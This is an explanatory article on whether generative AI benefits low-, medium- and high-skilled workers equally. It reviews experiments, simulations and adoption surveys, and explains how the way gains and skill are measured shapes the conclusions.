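# Does generative AI benefit low-, medium- and high-skilled workers equally?

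## The question and how gains are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have been measuring how such software affects people's work, including whether it helps low-, medium- and high-skilled workers equally. Skill here means how well a worker does a job without AI. Researchers rank workers as low-, medium- or high-skilled relative to the group they are studying, so a low-skilled lawyer in one study may earn more than every high-skilled support agent in another.

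The findings seem to contradict each other. When workers do a task with an AI assistant, the weaker ones often improve most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 15 per cent overall but by about 30 per cent among the less skilled and less experienced. It also describes an experiment in which AI closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between more- and less-educated adults. But *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) simulates a competitive labour platform where employers get information from AI about workers' ability and effort. In that simulation, the welfare gain for high-ability workers was about eight times the gain for low-ability ones.

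*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews this literature and finds similarly mixed results. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, the evidence on complex tasks is mixed, and some market data show falling demand for novices. More than 70 per cent of the experiments reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so the equalizing result is best established for a rather narrow kind of work.

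A good deal of the contradiction comes from researchers counting different things as a gain, and different people as skilled.

### Output, pay, employment and welfare

A worker can gain output, pay, a job, or welfare (what remains after costs). A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. For example, three hypothetical freelancers write product descriptions and sell them by the piece. AI speeds up all three, and because descriptions are now easier to get, the price of each one falls by a quarter.

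| Worker | Pieces a day without AI | Pieces a day with AI | Gain in output | Daily earnings without AI, at $10 a piece | Daily earnings with AI, at $7.50 a piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 10 | 15 | 50% | $100 | $112.50 |
| Medium-skilled | 20 | 28 | 40% | $200 | $210 |
| High-skilled | 40 | 50 | 25% | $400 | $375 |

The low-skilled worker has the largest percentage gain in output, and the ratio gap (one worker's output divided by another's) narrows, with the high-skilled worker now writing about 3.3 times as much as the low-skilled one, down from four times. But the absolute gap (the difference in output) widens from 30 pieces a day to 35, because a 25% gain on 40 pieces adds 10, while a 50% gain on 10 pieces adds 5. The absolute gap shrinks only if the weaker worker's percentage gain exceeds the stronger worker's by a factor larger than the initial ratio between their outputs.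 Here that ratio is four, so the low-skilled worker's output would have to more than double. A researcher who reports percentages and one who reports pieces per day could therefore reach opposite conclusions about inequality among the same three people.

Pay can fall even when output rises. The high-skilled freelancer writes 25 per cent more but earns $25 a day less. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make the same point about electricians who install cable, whose wages fall if the price of installation drops faster than output rises. They argue that expertise earns a premium only when somebody needs it and few people have it. US air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both work to prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards around $40,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn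 to be a crossing guard in one to three days. A tool that gives many more people an expertise may therefore raise everyone's output while removing the scarcity that made the expertise well paid.

Now suppose the price stays at $10 and customers still want only 70 pieces a day. With AI, the two stronger workers can write 78 between them, so the low-skilled worker is no longer needed, despite having improved the most. A comparison of earnings among the people still working would then show a smaller gap than before, but only because the lowest earner had dropped out of the data.

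Employment can also rise while relative pay falls. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes, since drivers no longer needed to know the streets. Existing drivers were worse off, but a much larger number of newcomers got work they preferred to their alternatives.

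Zhang defines a worker's welfare as pay minus the cost of effort, or *w* − *c*(*e*, *θ*), where *w* is pay, *e* is effort and *θ* is the worker's ability. The cost *c* rises at an increasing rate with effort, so working harder lowers a worker's welfare unless pay rises enough to offset it. In the simulated competitive market, medium-ability workers raised their effort most (10.2 per cent, against 7.2 for high-ability and 7.7 for low-ability workers), but welfare rose most for the high-ability group.

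The welfare of a whole market is the sum of what employers and workers gain. The employer gains *V* − *w*, the value of the work minus the pay, and the worker gains *w* − *c*. Pay cancels out in the sum, which leaves *V* − *c*. This is a sensible measure of a market's efficiency, but it doesn't show how the gains are divided. Market welfare can rise while workers end up worse off, if employers gain more than workers lose.

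### Four stand-ins for skill

Researchers can't observe skill directly, so they use proxies. The customer-support study used past performance and time in the job, while the education experiment used schooling. Simulations largely avoid this problem because the modeller assigns each worker a type. On Zhang's simulated platform, about 30 per cent of workers are high-ability, 20 per cent medium and 50 per cent low.

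A result for one measure of skill may not hold for another. A quick, capable person in the second month of a job counts as low-skilled if skill is measured by experience, and AI may supply product knowledge that this worker would have gained anyway in a few more months. A colleague with ten years in the job and poor results has a different problem, which the same tool may or may not address. Past output depends partly on luck. Someone who had an unusually bad month will tend to do better the next month with or without AI, so a before-and-after comparison of the weakest performers overstates the tool's benefit unless there is a similar group without it. An assigned type avoids these problems but is cleaner than anything a real employer will encounter.

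The difference between these measures matters most when people generalise from a single firm to society at large. Novices and veterans in one call centre passed the same hiring process and do the same job with the same software, whereas high-school and university graduates mostly do different jobs. If AI raises the weakest programmer's output by 40 per cent and the best programmer's by 10 per cent, but does nothing for a cleaner, the ratio between the best and weakest programmers' output shrinks while the gap between programmers and cleaners widens.

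*AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, objects to drawing economy-wide conclusions from studies of single occupations because, in the near term, the productivity boosts could go disproportionately to high-income workers. The education experiment comes closer to the social question because it compares people with different schooling, but it gave both groups the same business problem, which employers seldom do.

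### Computers, education and the case for reopening the question

Until recently, most economists expected new technology to favour educated workers. Computers were good at tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and filing. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, by the MIT labour economist David Autor (2024), describes how computers took over much of the clerical and production work in the middle of the pay scale, while giving doctors, lawyers and managers cheap information to use in their judgments. Many people who would once have had clerical jobs competed for cleaning and food-service work instead, which held down wages there. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, meaning technology that raises demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025) compares this demand with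 the supply of educated workers, which grew more slowly just when computers arrived. Average schooling rose by almost 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade for those born between 1951 and 1993. Rising returns to education explain 75 per cent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000.

For the years from 2000 to 2023 the figure is only 33 per cent, and the pay premium for a college degree has been flat since 2015, which the older model failed to predict. The pattern was therefore already weakening when generative AI appeared. Unlike earlier computer programs, generative AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. It can therefore be applied to work that programmers could never specify in advance, such as drafting a legal argument or choosing a treatment. Educated workers kept these tasks through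 four decades of computerization. Katz also distinguishes between classical computing, which largely automates routine tasks, and AI, which could automate non-routine ones. If it does, it is no longer clear that technology will favour educated workers.

### Autor's hope and Acemoglu's caution

Autor argues that although computers made elite judgment more valuable, AI might guide workers without elite credentials through decisions that now belong to doctors, lawyers or software engineers. That would improve these workers' jobs and weaken the professions' control over their services. Enthusiasts tend to omit two qualifications. The argument applies to workers with relevant foundational training (a nail gun helps a roofer but endangers a hobbyist), which suggests that it fits the middle of the skill range better than the bottom. Autor also says explicitly that he is describing what is attainable,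 not making a forecast.

Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, is more sceptical in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across demographic groups, but he finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality in labour income. He also expects the gap between income from capital and income from work to widen. One of his theoretical results is directly relevant to the task experiments. AI can make low-skilled workers more productive at some of their tasks and still increase inequality if it creates no new tasks for them. This can happen when prices fall, as in the cable example.

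The two economists' positions are closer than they look, and in 2026 they published a joint one with Simon Johnson. Acemoglu and colleagues treat tools that let less expert people do experts' work as a separate category, "expertise-leveling" technology. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which gives a medical technician a blood-oxygen reading that once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the skills of the people who used to do the job become less scarce and therefore less valuable, unless those people can move on to harder cases. In their scheme, only technology that creates new expert tasks is unambiguously good for workers, and they argue that companies underinvest in it because automation looks more profitable.

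They also expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most work, because they consider it too unreliable to act alone. This seems the part of their case most likely to become outdated, since it depends on AI continuing to need a trained person to work with it. That person's training loses value with each task AI can do alone.

Autor and Acemoglu were both still concerned in October 2026. *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Autor's warning to young professionals about an "illusion of competence". *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (IANS, 2026) reported Acemoglu's view that AI's current direction risks increasing inequality unless developers turn to tools that complement workers.

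### From one task to a whole market

How a worker's output affects their pay depends on how employers set pay. In the simplest account, the market is competitive and many employers bid for each worker. If a worker brings in $200 a day and earns $150, a rival can offer $160 and still profit, and the bidding continues until pay is close to $200. An employer with no rivals can hold pay near the least that the worker will accept.

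Employers base pay offers on what they expect a worker to produce, because they can rarely see skill before they hire. If the three freelancers, whose work was worth $100, $200 and $400 a day before AI, applied for permanent jobs and employers couldn't tell them apart, each would be paid the average of about $233. If employers then learned each worker's skill, pay would move to $100, $200 and $400. The high-skilled worker would gain $167 a day and the low-skilled worker would lose $133, even though nobody's output had changed. AI can make employers better or worse at judging skill. It makes them better at it in Zhang's simulation, but on the freelance market studied in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), AI-written applications take so little effort to produce that they stop employers from identifying the high-ability workers.

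Measured gains also depend on how much of the economy has had time to adjust. An experiment with a few hundred people measures an effect in partial equilibrium, meaning that prices, the number of jobs and the make-up of the workforce stay the same because the group is too small to change them. General equilibrium is the state after all of these have adjusted. The adjustments can reverse a result, as the falling price did for the high-skilled freelancer, or weaken it. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, uses résumé data to build a general-equilibrium model in which young workers choose their first occupation partly for what it will teach them. When automation affects one occupation in the model, some of them start their careers elsewhere. As a result, relative wages respond less to automation, and the gains are more even across workers with different types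 of skill.

Such adjustments take years, and the people who make them are often not those who lost the work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that most theoretical models compare the economy before and after a technology but leave out the transition, when displaced workers may be unemployed or have skills that no longer fit the available jobs.

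## Help with the task, and why weaker workers often gain most

AI's effect on skill gaps is easiest to see in experiments on a single task, where prices, jobs and colleagues stay the same. In most of these experiments, weaker workers improve more than stronger ones. The usual explanation is that AI supplies things good workers already have, such as product knowledge, a sensible structure for a report or a tactful way to refuse a customer. Lacking any one of these holds a worker back even when the rest of the work is good, so getting it from AI helps a lot, while workers who already have them all mostly save time.

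In a simple model, a worker submits the better of two drafts, their own, of quality *s*, or the AI's, of quality *a*. Anyone who writes worse than the AI gains *a* − *s*, and everyone else gains nothing. If the AI's draft scores 6, workers who would score 3, 5 and 8 alone now score 6, 6 and 8, and the gap between the best and the worst falls from five points to two.

The model assumes that workers can tell which draft is better, and that nobody can combine their own skill with the AI's to produce something better than either draft. If strong workers can combine the two this way, they may gain most, as they did in some experiments with entrepreneurs and student debaters.

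*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an early writing experiment that comes close to the pure case. In January and February 2023, 453 college-educated professionals were each given two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second. People in the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised quality by 0.45 standard deviations (SD). Participants with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those with a high grade saved about as much time but kept the same grade.

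The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT but only 0.14 with it, so how well people wrote alone did little to predict their grades when they used it. The gap between the writers narrowed largely because many of them were submitting ChatGPT's work. A third reported submitting its first output unedited, and those who did edit it typically spent only a few minutes doing so. Their grades were no higher than the ones evaluators gave to raw ChatGPT output.

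### Does it work across levels of schooling?

All of those writers had been to college. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different amounts of schooling. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The 520 "less educated" participants had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the 654 "more educated" participants had completed more than half.

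Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food-delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. In their reply, participants had to answer three questions about the cause and propose a solution. About half of them could consult an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that already had the report. A top prize worth more than fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage gave participants a reason to try.

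An AI model graded the replies from 0 to 10, with two-thirds of the weight on content and one-third on writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the assistant, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was above 0.9. The table gives scores in standard deviations, with the average for less-educated people without AI set to zero.

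| Outcome | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, AI | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 | 1.242 | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Content (SD) | 0 | 1.166 | 0.525 | 1.302 | 0.525 | 0.136 |
| Writing (SD) | 0 | 1.201 | 0.503 | 1.323 | 0.503 | 0.122 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |
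| Minutes on the task | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Follow-up, with no AI for anyone (SD) | 0 | 0.171 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

The assistant raised the overall score by 1.242 SD for the less educated and by 0.834 SD for the more educated, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. Less-educated people with AI also did much better than more-educated people without it. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD, so the gap may have disappeared, or more than half of it may be left.

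Without AI, 50.5 per cent of the less educated and 35.3 per cent of the more educated missed the root cause of the problem. With AI, 15.9 and 11.9 per cent missed it. The assistant eliminated about two-thirds of the failures in both groups. The gap narrowed because the less educated had been failing more often, which means a tool can narrow a gap without being especially suited to weaker workers.

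Cruces and colleagues also analysed the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. More- and less-educated people relied on it about equally. They sent almost three messages each on average, asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's components, and in two-thirds of cases told the AI to draft the reply. But more-educated people gave it more detailed guidance on how to think through the problem (by 0.174 SD) and were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request. Less-educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's text whole, while more-educated people more often paraphrased it or combined it with their own writing. These differences may explain why some of the gap between the groups remained, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't vary how people used the tool.

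Straight after the task, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without the assistant. People who had been given the assistant earlier did no worse than those who had worked alone, which suggests they hadn't simply handed their thinking over to it. Earlier access raised the less-educated group's follow-up score by 0.171 SD, while the more-educated group's gain of 0.071 SD was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups was 0.200 SD among people who had been given the assistant and 0.300 SD among those who hadn't, but the difference between those gaps could easily be chance. The assistant had nearly closed the gap in the quality of replies during the task, but a clear gap remained when people worked without it a few minutes later.

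Among people who asked the AI for help with most of the task, those who spent longer on it retained more. Those who took longer than the median scored 0.732 SD in the follow-up, while the quicker ones scored 0.065 SD. Their scores on the task were almost identical (1.878 and 1.972 SD). People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may already have been more conscientious. The follow-up is also a weak test of learning, because remembering the answer to one problem doesn't show that someone can solve the next.

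The size of the narrowing also depends on the task. Cruces and colleagues piloted theirs to make sure it was challenging for less educated people but possible without AI. That was reasonable, since AI can only narrow a gap that already exists, and they mention a British experiment in which people with more schooling did no better than others even without AI. But the three-quarters narrowing was measured on a task where schooling mattered and GPT-4.1 was good, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

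### Where the know-how comes from

In the customer-support study, the AI assistant drew much of its know-how from the best people in the same job, whereas a general chatbot draws on an enormous collection of text by strangers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a company that sells software to small American businesses. Most worked in the Philippines. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, largely because problems were hard to diagnose. Starting mainly in autumn 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies during the chat and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it.

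The developers trained the assistant on past chats, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. For example, good agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which keeps them from spending half an hour on the wrong problem. They may never have written this habit down or even noticed it, but a model that learns from examples can pick it up and suggest the right question to a newcomer.

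Agents received the tool at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare the progress of agents who had it with that of agents who didn't have it yet. Issues resolved per hour rose by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The researchers ranked agents on an index of speed, success in resolving issues and customer satisfaction. Output rose by 36 per cent in the bottom fifth and didn't change significantly in the top fifth. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

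Several other results suggest that the tool was passing on good agents' practices, rather than just typing faster:

- The messages of low- and high-skilled agents became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a larger change than it sounds, because a high-skilled agent's own messages from before and after the rollout scored only 0.67. Most of the rewriting was by the low-skilled agents.
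- Agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month became about 25 per cent more productive, against 10 per cent for those who followed them least.
- Holding constant how common a problem was overall, the assistant cut chat times by 15 per cent for the problems an agent had seen least and by 10 per cent for those the agent had seen most.
- When the software crashed, agents who had been following its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the benefit grew with months of use. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such improvement.

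None of this is conclusive. Messages can become more alike because customers start asking about different things, agents who follow advice may differ from those who don't, and crashes were rare enough to make the estimates noisy. The result on unfamiliar problems is probably the most convincing, because it fits with the AI substituting for experience and is hard to explain if the AI merely saves typing. It also suggests that whether a worker is "low-skilled" depends partly on the problem, since a veteran who has never handled wage garnishment (deducting a debt from someone's pay) is a novice at it.

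The system did very little for the top agents' own output, even though it was trained on their chats and helped their colleagues catch up.

### When the worker is already better than the AI

Workers who write better than the AI sometimes follow it anyway, although in the simple model they ignore it and lose nothing. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment is older than the article, since the working paper dates from September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

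On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better answers than those without it. According to Cruces and colleagues, consultants who started in the bottom half improved more than twice as much, in percentage terms, as those in the top half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set a business case that they had picked because GPT-4 would handle it badly. On that case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. They trusted the tool too much, even though they were specialists working in their own field. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

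The assistant had a similar but milder effect on the best support agents, slightly lowering their resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Yet they followed its suggestions more and more over the months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that even agents who could write a better reply find it hard to resist an adequate one that is a click away.

The difference between weaker and stronger workers may have been starker in Alibaba's customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a four-week trial there in early 2024 with 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. The company randomly gave about half of them an assistant that used its own Qwen models to diagnose the customer's issue and propose a solution. On a five-point scale, customer ratings rose by only 0.042 points on average. But they rose by an estimated 0.812 points for the fifth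 of agents with the lowest previous ratings, and fell by an estimated 0.283 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top fifth also came back with the same problem slightly more often.

Ni and colleagues think this loss arose because the tool disrupted the way top agents juggled several customers at once. With AI, these agents spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a conversation, when the assistant was no longer helping. Poor suggestions and heavy use don't explain the loss well, since top agents' suggestions weren't noticeably worse and they used the assistant in only 18 per cent of chats, against 39 per cent for the bottom fifth. If Ni and colleagues are right, part of the narrowing came from the best agents getting worse. However, there are good reasons to doubt the size of both the gain and the loss.

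### Could the narrowing be an artefact?

Four things could make weaker workers appear to gain more than they do, or make the result look more general than it is. The table shows which studies each one affects. It includes an experiment on software developers by Cui and colleagues.

| Study | AI tested | Measure of skill | Score ceiling | Regression to the mean | Short, set task | Hiring filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
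| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Education | Slight | No | Yes | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 | Past performance; time in the job | No | Possible for performance, not for time in the job | No | Yes |
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | Grade on a first task | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | Score on a first task | Possible | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen | Past customer ratings | Slight | Probable | No | Yes |
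| Cui and colleagues | A coding assistant | Experience | No | No | No | Yes |

**Regression to the mean** is the rebound that tends to follow an unluckily bad score, with or without AI. Noy and Zhang could allow for it by comparing low scorers who had ChatGPT with low scorers who didn't. Their grades were very noisy, and different evaluators' grades for the same piece of writing correlated at only 0.44. But the noise was the same in both groups, so it can't explain why first grades predicted second grades so much better without ChatGPT than with it. The Argentine experiment avoids the problem because it grouped people by schooling, not by an earlier score that bad luck could have lowered.

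Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged agents' performance over three months, which removes some of the luck. They also found that raw output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas regression to the mean would have pulled the top third down. Regression therefore can't explain the whole result, but some of the 36 per cent gain could still come from it. Their results by time in the job are more reliable, because luck doesn't determine when somebody started work. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing.

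The Alibaba figures look the most vulnerable, even though the company assigned the tool at random. Agents were ranked on four weeks of ratings, about 33 for an average agent. Individual ratings varied so much (an SD of 1.8 points) that chance alone would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3. Many agents in the bottom fifth must have been there partly through bad luck and should have recovered somewhat without help. Yet the bottom fifth's ratings with AI rose by 0.797 points, from 2.184 to 2.981, slightly less than the 0.812 that Ni and colleagues attribute to the AI. Both numbers can be right only if similar agents without AI did not recover at all, which is hard to believe.

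The average effect supports the same conclusion. If we weight each fifth of agents equally and count the insignificant effect in the fourth as zero, the five effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall estimate of 0.042. Weaker agents may well have gained more, but the rebound has probably inflated both their gain and the top agents' loss.

A scale with a maximum can narrow a gap mechanically, because people near the top have little room to improve. In the Argentine experiment, about 13 per cent of less-educated and 21 per cent of more-educated people with AI scored in the top band (9.75 to 10). Most people therefore still had room to improve, but the cap held back the more educated a little more, so the true narrowing may be slightly smaller than three-quarters. The seven-point scale in the writing experiment is a bigger worry. A writer who got a 6 the first time could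 gain at most one point, and graders may not be able to tell an excellent press release from an even better one. The best reply to this objection comes from the support agents, whose output was measured in issues resolved per hour. That measure has no maximum, yet the top agents didn't speed up overall.

A self-contained task that takes twenty minutes suits a chatbot unusually well. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. When they surveyed participants two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it didn't know enough about their customers or products.

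In programming, the gain from AI can depend heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI coding tools and productivity. The average gain was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two was statistically distinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis found no significant difference by programmers' level of experience, though with so few studies it could easily have missed one. These figures are average gains and don't measure whether AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger programmers. But if AI helps much less in companies than in the laboratory, any narrowing it causes will probably be smaller there too.

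However, it need not vanish. The support agents were doing their ordinary jobs for months, as were the 4,867 developers in three company experiments by Cui and colleagues, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, a coding assistant raised the developers' completed tasks by 26 per cent on average, and by more among the less experienced.

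Boston Consulting Group takes about 1 per cent of its applicants, so a consultant in its bottom half is still a strong performer by almost any other standard. Support agents and developers have passed a selection process too. This selection limits the range of skill, and it may also affect how much the weaker workers gain. An employer who hires someone with clumsy English has probably seen another strength in them, such as a talent for diagnosing faults. An AI that fixes the English then lets them make better use of that talent. Applicants the employer turned down might have neither skill, so better wording would do less for them.

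This objection doesn't apply to the Argentine experiment, because the researchers recruited from survey panels instead of a workforce. Even so, everyone in it had completed secondary school and could use a personal computer, and about a third of the eligible people who started the experiment didn't finish it. Adults who left school early, or who struggle to read a two-page report, don't appear in any of these studies. Autor's condition, that AI helps those who already have some relevant foundation, would matter most for them.

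## Who uses AI, and who uses it well

In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets AI. In ordinary working life, people have it only if they choose to use it or their employer supplies it, and less-educated workers use it a good deal less. A tool can therefore help its weaker users most and still do more for stronger workers as a group. If people who don't use AI gain nothing from it, then

average gain of a group = share of the group who use AI × average gain per user.

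Suppose that 33 per cent of less-skilled workers and 75 per cent of more-skilled workers use AI, and that it raises output by 30 per cent for each less-skilled user and 10 per cent for each more-skilled user. Averaged over users and non-users, the gain is 9.9 per cent for the less-skilled group (0.33 × 30) and 7.5 per cent for the more-skilled group (0.75 × 10). The less-skilled group's lead is small even though each of its users gains three times as much. If its users gained 20 per cent instead, its average gain would be 6.6 per cent, less than the more-skilled group's. At these rates of use, less-skilled users have to gain about 2.3 times as much as more-skilled users (75/33) for their group to keep up.

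That condition is hard to meet. In the experiment with Argentine adults, less-educated people gained only about 1.5 times as much as more-educated people (1.242 SD against 0.834). If only 33 per cent of the less educated and 75 per cent of the more educated had used AI, and gains per user had stayed the same, the average gains would have been 0.41 and 0.63 SD. The gap between the groups would then have grown from 0.55 to 0.76 SD instead of shrinking to 0.14. The customer-support result depends less on who uses AI, because the top fifth of agents gained roughly nothing, so their average gain would be small even if they all used it.

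*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the sum down further, by task. The proportional gain in total output is Σ *ω*ₜ*a*ₜ*g*ₜ, where *ω*ₜ is the share of all work that consists of task *t*, *a*ₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *g*ₜ is the gain for those who do. Most experiments measure only *g*, and only for a single task. If AI makes a shop manager 30 per cent more productive at writing emails, but emails take up a tenth of the day, the manager's overall output rises by 3 per cent. An analyst who gains only 10 per cent, but on tasks that fill six-tenths of the day, gains more overall, at 6 per cent.

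### Use at home and use at work

*Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) uses Census data to report AI use of 33 per cent among people without a high-school diploma and 75 per cent among people with a bachelor's degree. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives 29.6 and 74.9 per cent, apparently from the same survey, and explains that the question was whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, for any purpose. The figures therefore don't measure use by workers, since a cleaner whose daughter asks ChatGPT about her homework counts as a user. The comparison also leaves out the large group in between. Among people whose education stopped at a high-school diploma, the figure was 46.1 per cent.

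Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. In May 2026, 62 per cent of respondents used generative AI, but only 45 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. That share of workers had risen from 33 per cent in August 2024, according to a summary by Equitable Growth, the research centre that published the paper.

Other surveys report different levels of AI use, mostly because their questions differ. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 55 per cent of workers had used AI on the job as of March 2026. But its examples of AI included voice recognition, and 30 per cent of those users hadn't used it in the past week. Excluding those people lowers the figure to a little under 40 per cent.

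Whatever the level, the education gap also appears at work. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that college graduates were more than twice as likely as other workers to have used AI in their jobs in the past year. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), an advocacy group's brief on an Ipsos poll of 1,533 people in the workforce, found a similar divide between white-collar and blue-collar workers. The last column of the table divides the higher rate by the lower. This ratio is how many times as much a user in the group with the lower rate would have to gain for the two groups' average gains to be equal.

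| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Lower group | Higher group | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAFacts, from Census data | June 2025 | Anyone in the household, any purpose, past two months | No high-school diploma: 29.6% | Bachelor's degree: 74.9% | 2.5 |
| Same | June 2025 | Same | High-school diploma: 46.1% | Bachelor's degree: 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Liberty Street Economics | November 2025 | At work, past 12 months | No college degree: 22.9% | College degree: 58.7% | 2.6 |
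| Same | November 2025 | Same | Earning under $50,000: 15.9% | Earning over $200,000: 66.3% | 4.2 |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | At work, to interpret, translate or summarize information | High school or less: 16% | Bachelor's degree or higher: 46% | 2.9 |
| Groundwork Collaborative | June 2026 | At work, at least monthly | Blue-collar: 21% | White-collar: 54% | 2.6 |

These ratios would fall if the less educated were catching up, but it isn't clear that they are. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), use at work grew steadily between April and November 2025 among people with at least some college education, but peaked in August and then declined among those with a high-school education or less. Each poll covered only about 1,100 to 1,250 adults of all education levels, so the decline could be noise.

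Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a survey of more than 17,000 US workers, looks at the quality of people's jobs instead of their schooling. It defines a "quality job" by pay, safety, prospects, say over decisions and working hours. By that definition, 41 per cent of workers have a quality job, including 52 per cent of employees who use AI at least weekly and 32 per cent of those who never use it. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports from the same study that 28 per cent of employees use AI at least weekly. Together, these figures imply that roughly 36 per cent of people in quality jobs use AI every week, against about 23 per cent of everyone else. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes the users as people who already held good jobs. That seems more likely than AI having made the jobs good, though a comparison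 at one point in time can't show which came first.

The differences between occupations are much larger. Bick and colleagues pooled four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 and found that 81 per cent of computer programmers and 80 per cent of chief executives used generative AI at work, compared with 14 per cent of janitors and 11 per cent of fast-food and counter workers. The nature of the work explains only part of these differences. Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Based on exposure, 54 per cent of receptionists would be expected to use AI, but only 8 per cent did. Among customer service representatives, 30 per cent used it, compared with a predicted 61 per cent.

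The low rate matters because customer service is the job in which AI helped beginners so much. The survey only captures use that people are aware of, so it may miss some representatives who have AI in their software without knowing it. Even so, most of the people who could benefit the way the support agents did seem not to have such a tool or not to use it.

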